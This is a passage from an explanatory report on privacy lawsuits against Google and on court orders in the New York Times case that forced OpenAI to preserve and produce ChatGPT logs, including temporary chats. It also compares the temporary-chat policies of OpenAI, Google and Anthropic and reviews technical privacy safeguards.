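A second lawsuit, also filed in 2020, concerned phone apps made by other companies. Many of these apps contain Google Analytics for Firebase, code that reports to Google on how people use an app. The plaintiffs, led by Anibal Rodriguez, said Google had promised that turning off the Web and App Activity setting would stop this collection, but continued it. Rodriguez testified that he expected turning the setting off to stop Google from collecting any data from his apps, PPC Land reports.

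On 3 September 2025, a jury in San Francisco ordered Google to pay $425.7 million. According to Fortune (2025), the case covered about 98 million smartphones between July 2016 and September 2024, so the award came to about $4 per device. MLex reports that $247.2 million was for Android users and $178.5 million for everyone else.

The jury found against Google on two privacy claims but cleared it under a California computer fraud law, Courthouse News reports. It also found inadequate proof of "malice, oppression or fraud"; such proof could have led to much larger punitive damages. The plaintiffs had asked for $31 billion, according to PYMNTS. Google said that the verdict reflected a misunderstanding of how its products work and that it would appeal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google’s Trial Loss Shows Distaste of Complicated Privacy Terms*.

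The plaintiffs then asked Judge Richard Seeborg to make Google give up $2.36 billion in profits and stop collecting the data. Google asked him to cancel the verdict and dissolve the class. On 30 January 2026 he refused all the requests. He found the estimate of Google's profits poorly supported and saw no proof of future harm serious enough to justify a ban.

He also explained why the users could claim damages as a group, which the court in Brown had not allowed. They argued that collecting data after promising not to was offensive in itself, and he considered this theory "perfectly susceptible to collective proof", according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Stuck With $425.7 Million Verdict in Privacy-Switch Case* (2026).

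Google tried again to have the verdict set aside. Under California law, an intrusion into someone's privacy must be "highly offensive" to a reasonable person. Google argued that its collection could not meet this standard because the data was pseudonymous, carrying a code in place of a name. It cited a federal appeals court ruling in favour of Microsoft over similar data. Seeborg refused again in late August 2026, according to Shopifreaks' *Google loses a second bid to overturn the $425 million privacy verdict* (2026).

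He also awarded the plaintiffs' lawyers $147 million, according to Daily Journal's *Google privacy class counsel awarded $147M in attorney fees* (2026). If the fee comes out of the award, as is common in US class actions, less than $3 per device would remain.

### What applies to "detached from your account"

Neither case involved temporary threads, which did not exist at the time. The cases also have limited force as precedent because Gonzalez Rogers's order does not bind other judges, a settlement does not resolve legal questions, and an appeal could still overturn the Rodriguez verdict. But they show how a court might interpret Google's promises about a private feature.

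Gonzalez Rogers looked closely at the impression Google created with the name, icon and wording of Incognito. Another judge could take the same approach to Google's phrase "completely detached from your account", its claim that a closed thread is "gone" and the greeting "Welcome, stranger". Gonzalez Rogers also thought that when Google said Chrome "won't" save users' history, they could read this as a promise. Google uses similar language when it says that temporary threads won't affect future personalization or enter the user's history.

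The Rodriguez verdict is most relevant to the data Google keeps outside the account. Google can be liable for collecting such data if people reasonably understood that it would not, even if it accurately describes the data as "not associated with your account". But Google discloses that it collects some data of this kind from temporary threads, so users have less reason to expect otherwise.

Google's disclosures about temporary threads are also more specific than those at issue in Brown. Its help page covers the 24-hour period and the exceptions for feedback and safety, whereas its old Privacy Policy did not address collection in private mode. That would help Google argue that users had fair notice, although the announcement mentions none of these limits and many people will never open the help page.

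It is unclear whether users could enforce the help page as a contract. In Brown, the judge thought a help page could be part of the contract because the Privacy Policy directed users to it by name. Seeborg had ruled earlier, in Rodriguez, that a link alone did not make a help page part of the contract.

The wiretap claims fit temporary threads poorly, because wiretap law is mainly about a third party listening in on a conversation between two others, and a person who asks AI Mode a question is talking to Google directly. In Rodriguez, the court dismissed a wiretap claim before trial, and Inside Class Actions notes that the law requires interception by a third party during transmission. A more plausible complaint would be that Google had kept a thread too long or used it to personalize later answers, but there is no public evidence that it has done either.

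The situation is much closer to Brown once the user opens a link from an answer. If the site uses Google Analytics, the browser sends Google the same kind of second message the plaintiffs objected to. A temporary thread in an ordinary window then protects the user less than Incognito would, because Chrome keeps the site's cookies and does not apply Incognito's default block on third-party cookies. Google has not promised that a temporary thread covers visits to other sites, but someone who has read that the feature is "Incognito like" might assume it does.

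## Temporary chats at OpenAI and other companies, and a court order to keep them

In the cases against Google, users complained that the company had collected data they thought it wouldn't. OpenAI, by contrast, wanted to delete conversations, as it had promised its users, but in 2025 a federal court in New York ordered it to keep them. For more than four months, the order also covered temporary chats in ChatGPT.

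### What ChatGPT's Temporary Chat hides

OpenAI's temporary chats are more flexible than Google's temporary threads. A user opens a new chat, selects "Temporary" and, before sending the first message, chooses "Personalized" or "Unpersonalized". Only a personalized chat can use ChatGPT's memory of the user, custom instructions (standing requests about how ChatGPT should answer) and plugins. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, the user cannot change this choice once the conversation starts. Both kinds stay out of the user's history and add nothing to memory, and OpenAI does not use them to improve its models.

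OpenAI promised in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* that temporary chats "won't use memory", and people who remember this could wrongly assume it is still always true. Someone who wants an answer free of stored context now has to check that the chat is unpersonalized. Even then, OpenAI may use information from earlier conversations for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

OpenAI may keep a copy of a temporary chat for up to 30 days, also for safety. According to a court filing by the News Plaintiffs (2026), a group of publishers suing the company, OpenAI first stores conversations in searchable "30-day tables", then deletes them or compresses them for longer storage. At a hearing in May 2026, OpenAI said that even conversations marked for deletion stay for 30 days "so that we can go back".

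If a user deletes an ordinary chat, OpenAI also schedules it for deletion within 30 days. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* lists exceptions for chats that the company has already disconnected from the account or must keep longer for security or legal reasons. OpenAI's description of temporary chats does not repeat these exceptions, but a court order applies even if a help page doesn't mention it.

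Eligible companies with ChatGPT Enterprise can retrieve their employees' temporary chats for 30 days through a compliance tool, even if the company has set a different retention period. A GPT, which is a customized version of ChatGPT, may also send data from a temporary chat to an outside service, which can keep it for longer than 30 days.

Unlike a temporary thread in AI Mode, a temporary chat in ChatGPT can become permanent. Suppose Elena uploads her employment contract, asks about a dispute with her manager, and then saves the chat. Her account's ordinary settings now apply, so ChatGPT may draw on the chat in later answers if memory is on, and OpenAI may train on it if she has not opted out. ChatGPT may also save the contract in her file library, where she would have to delete it separately from the chat.

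### The order of May 2025

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023, accusing them of copying millions of its articles without permission. Other publishers brought similar cases. The publishers objected to the use of their articles in training and argued that ChatGPT sometimes reproduced them in its answers. To prove the second claim, they wanted ChatGPT's output logs, which record what users typed and what ChatGPT answered.

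In January 2025 the publishers asked the court to make OpenAI preserve these logs. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handled disputes over evidence in the case, refused to order "wholesale preservation". But she asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymize the chats that users had asked it to delete. By May, OpenAI had not told her whether it would do so without a court order.

On 13 May, Wang's *Order* (2025) directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" until the court decided otherwise, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it. The order covered temporary chats because OpenAI normally deletes them.

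Brad Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer, explained which customers the order affected in *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025).

| Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team | ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu |
| Businesses using OpenAI's models through its API, the connection for other companies' software | API customers with a Zero Data Retention agreement |

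Someone with a personal account therefore had less protection than an employee whose company had an Enterprise contract.

### Why the publishers wanted deleted chats

OpenAI argued that the tens of billions of conversations users had not deleted were enough. Wang questioned whether the deleted ones were different. At the January hearing, she imagined someone who uses ChatGPT to get around the Times's paywall, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete everything. If many people did that, a sample of the remaining chats would make copying look rarer than it was. In her *Order* (2025) of 16 May, she refused to reconsider, repeated the example and noted that OpenAI had not answered it.

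OpenAI appealed to Sidney Stein, the district judge in charge of the case. He rejected the appeal on 26 June, saying it was a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

The inference is reasonable, but at that stage nobody had shown that deleted chats contained more copied articles than other chats. People also delete conversations about their health, their marriage or their employer. According to OpenAI, the publishers estimated that only 0.006% of the data might be relevant, and OpenAI thought even that was too high. At that rate, a billion deleted chats would include about 60,000 relevant ones. Those could be valuable evidence, but to preserve them OpenAI would have to keep more than 999.9 million irrelevant chats.

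### OpenAI's privacy objection

OpenAI (2025) argued in a brief of 23 May that its users owned their conversations and should decide which to delete. It mentioned people who use ChatGPT to plan a household budget, write wedding vows or draft a confidential business plan. It compared the order to making Google stop all Gmail users from deleting emails because a few might have sent each other copyrighted articles. It also objected to the cost of building new systems to store the data.

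OpenAI proposed two alternatives. If the publishers could identify users who had obtained their articles through ChatGPT, it would preserve those users' future chats. It also offered two random, anonymized samples, one of chats it normally kept and one that also included chats it normally deleted. Experts could compare the samples to see whether deleted chats really were different.

The publishers rejected this. The second sample would have tested Wang's concern directly, with much less harm to users' privacy. But OpenAI would still have had to keep some chats past their deletion date to create it, and if those chats had turned out to be different, OpenAI would already have deleted most of the others.

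At a hearing on 27 May, Wang tried to reassure users that their data would not become public and that the order was "not forever", according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). Lightcap wrote that OpenAI stored the data separately, that only a small legal and security team could access it, and that the order did not change what the company trained on. The order therefore made little difference to users who were mainly worried about model training, but those who had chosen the feature so that no copy would exist lost that protection.

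### How the duty ended

On 9 October 2025, the court approved an agreement between the publishers and OpenAI. The Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's general duty to keep new data as of 26 September, so the company could go back to deleting temporary chats on its usual schedule.

Under the agreement, OpenAI still had to keep most of the data it had already set aside. The exception was data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. OpenAI could delete a temporary chat made in Lyon in June 2025, for example, but had to keep one made in Chicago. It also agreed to keep preserving chats from accounts linked to nearly 90 website domains listed by the publishers, most of them apparently news sites, wherever the users were.

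In an update on 22 October, OpenAI said the remaining data came from April to September 2025. It said it would not give this data to the Times, the court or anyone else "at this time". The publishers would need a further agreement or order to see the preserved chats.

### The separate dispute over 20 million logs

The publishers also sought conversations that OpenAI had kept in the ordinary way. They first asked for 120 million logs from December 2022 to November 2024, then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million as a first step. These logs predate the deleted chats from 2025, though headlines about them could easily give the impression that OpenAI was handing over those chats.

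In October 2025 OpenAI changed its position. It now wanted to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. In her *Order* of 7 November, Wang told OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations after removing identifying details. She thought this and a protective order restricting use of the material gave users enough protection.

OpenAI objected again in a letter of 12 November, which Simon Willison (2025) quotes on his blog, warning of "a dangerous precedent" that would let anyone suing an AI company demand tens of millions of conversations without first narrowing the request. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* reports that the publishers had already argued, in a letter to Wang of 30 October, that OpenAI could hardly call its own lengthy anonymization inadequate. The publishers had a point, though removing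 names does not always make a long conversation anonymous.

Wang refused to reconsider in December, and Judge Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. Andrew Lee (2026) explains in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* why the judges thought even unrelated chats mattered. OpenAI claimed fair use, a US copyright rule that permits some copying without permission. Fair use depends partly on whether the new product harms the market for the original, and a broad range of chats could show whether people used ChatGPT as a substitute for newspapers. Judge Stein accepted that users had sincere privacy interests, but noted that they had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily, unlike people whose phone calls had been wiretapped.

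OpenAI had meanwhile produced the logs in December, with more than 19 billion redactions made by an AI tool. According to the News Plaintiffs, Wang said this came to over a thousand redactions per log and called the result unusable. OpenAI supplied a less redacted version in January.

On 9 March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over two more collections, of 78 million and 10 million logs. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows AI copyright cases, quotes her instruction that the two sides first agree on how to de-identify them. The logs predate a filter OpenAI introduced to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). They might therefore show more copying than later chats.

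In July the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI. They accused it of deleting billions of conversations after the Times sued, including temporary chats, and of continuing to delete some after the May 2025 order. They said OpenAI had to replace more than a million of the 20 million selected logs because it had deleted the originals. *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI denied violating the order. If the publishers are right, OpenAI told users, who had no way to check, that it was keeping their deleted chats when some of those chats were already gone.

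In early November the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on whether the court could decide the copyright claims without a trial, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

### What a short deletion period can do

Companies set their own deletion periods, but in the United States a company involved in a lawsuit must preserve relevant evidence, which can mean suspending its usual deletion. Three lawyers, Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, conclude from Wang's orders in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025) that courts will not accept a conflict with privacy law, by itself, as an excuse for destroying evidence. They advise companies to build systems that can pause deletion for particular users, regions or products, which would make future preservation orders easier for AI companies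 to obey.

A short retention period still helps, because a court cannot make a company keep what it has already deleted. Suppose Nadia described some worrying symptoms in a temporary chat on 20 April 2025. If OpenAI used its full 30 days, it would have been due to delete the chat on 20 May, a week after Wang's order, so it would have had to keep the chat. With a 24-hour limit like the one in AI Mode, the chat would have been gone three weeks before the order. With a two-month period like the one in the Gemini app, even a chat from late March would still have existed when the order was made.

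This probably also explains why the data OpenAI set aside starts in April, although the order came in mid-May. The oldest temporary chats still waiting for deletion that day were about 30 days old.

The June chat is different because the order was already in force when Nadia wrote it. OpenAI had to keep it, and a 24-hour limit would have made no difference. Under such an order, a company must keep new chats until the court lifts the order. Users may not know about the order when they type, and they usually cannot withdraw the conversation afterwards.

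A court could also make a similar order against Google if AI Mode conversations became relevant to a lawsuit. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, argues that companies that care about privacy should collect less data and keep it no longer than they need it.

### Anthropic's incognito chats

Anthropic calls temporary chats with its chatbot, Claude, incognito chats. As of April 2026, according to a summary of Anthropic's help pages by the software vendor AICollab Nexus, these chats stayed out of Claude's history and memory, and Anthropic did not train on them. It kept them for about 30 days for security, or longer if it had flagged a chat or an organization's policy required it. This is close to OpenAI's practice. These details may have changed, and the summary is out of date on the Gemini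 app, for which it gives the old retention period of 72 hours.

In August 2025, a federal court in California also ordered Anthropic to produce a sample of five million records in a copyright case brought by music publishers. Wang cited that decision when she ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million logs. Willison expected some of OpenAI's paying API customers to move to companies whose retention promises no court had overridden, though a court could override those promises too if the new company were sued.

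### Technical alternatives to a promise of deletion

OpenAI's Zero Data Retention service avoids most of this problem. It is available to business customers who connect their own software to OpenAI's models. OpenAI answers their questions without logging the questions or the answers. Wang's order did not affect these customers because OpenAI had no stored conversations to preserve. A court might try to make a company start recording conversations, but that would be a bigger step than telling it to stop deleting them.

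The protection has limits. OpenAI's computers still process the question in readable form, so the customer has to trust OpenAI not to save it. The customer's own software may also keep a copy. If a clinic built a chatbot on this service and stored the conversations, a court could order the clinic to preserve them.

Other designs try to reduce this need for trust. A service can encrypt saved chats with a key that only the user's device holds. A court order may still require the company to keep the encrypted file, but the company cannot read it. This protects stored chats better than new questions, because a language model normally needs readable text to produce an answer. To protect new questions too, a company can run the model in a sealed area of a computer's hardware that its own staff cannot inspect. The user's device can check which software is running there before it sends anything.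 The user still has to trust the hardware and the published software, but no longer relies only on the company's word.

A service can also make chats harder to link to a person by sending them through an intermediary, which removes the account name and internet address before passing the text to the company that runs the model. That company can read the question but does not learn from the connection who asked it. If it had to preserve its logs, they would contain the text without the sender's name or address. This works well for a question like "How do I treat a burn?" but not for one that identifies the sender.
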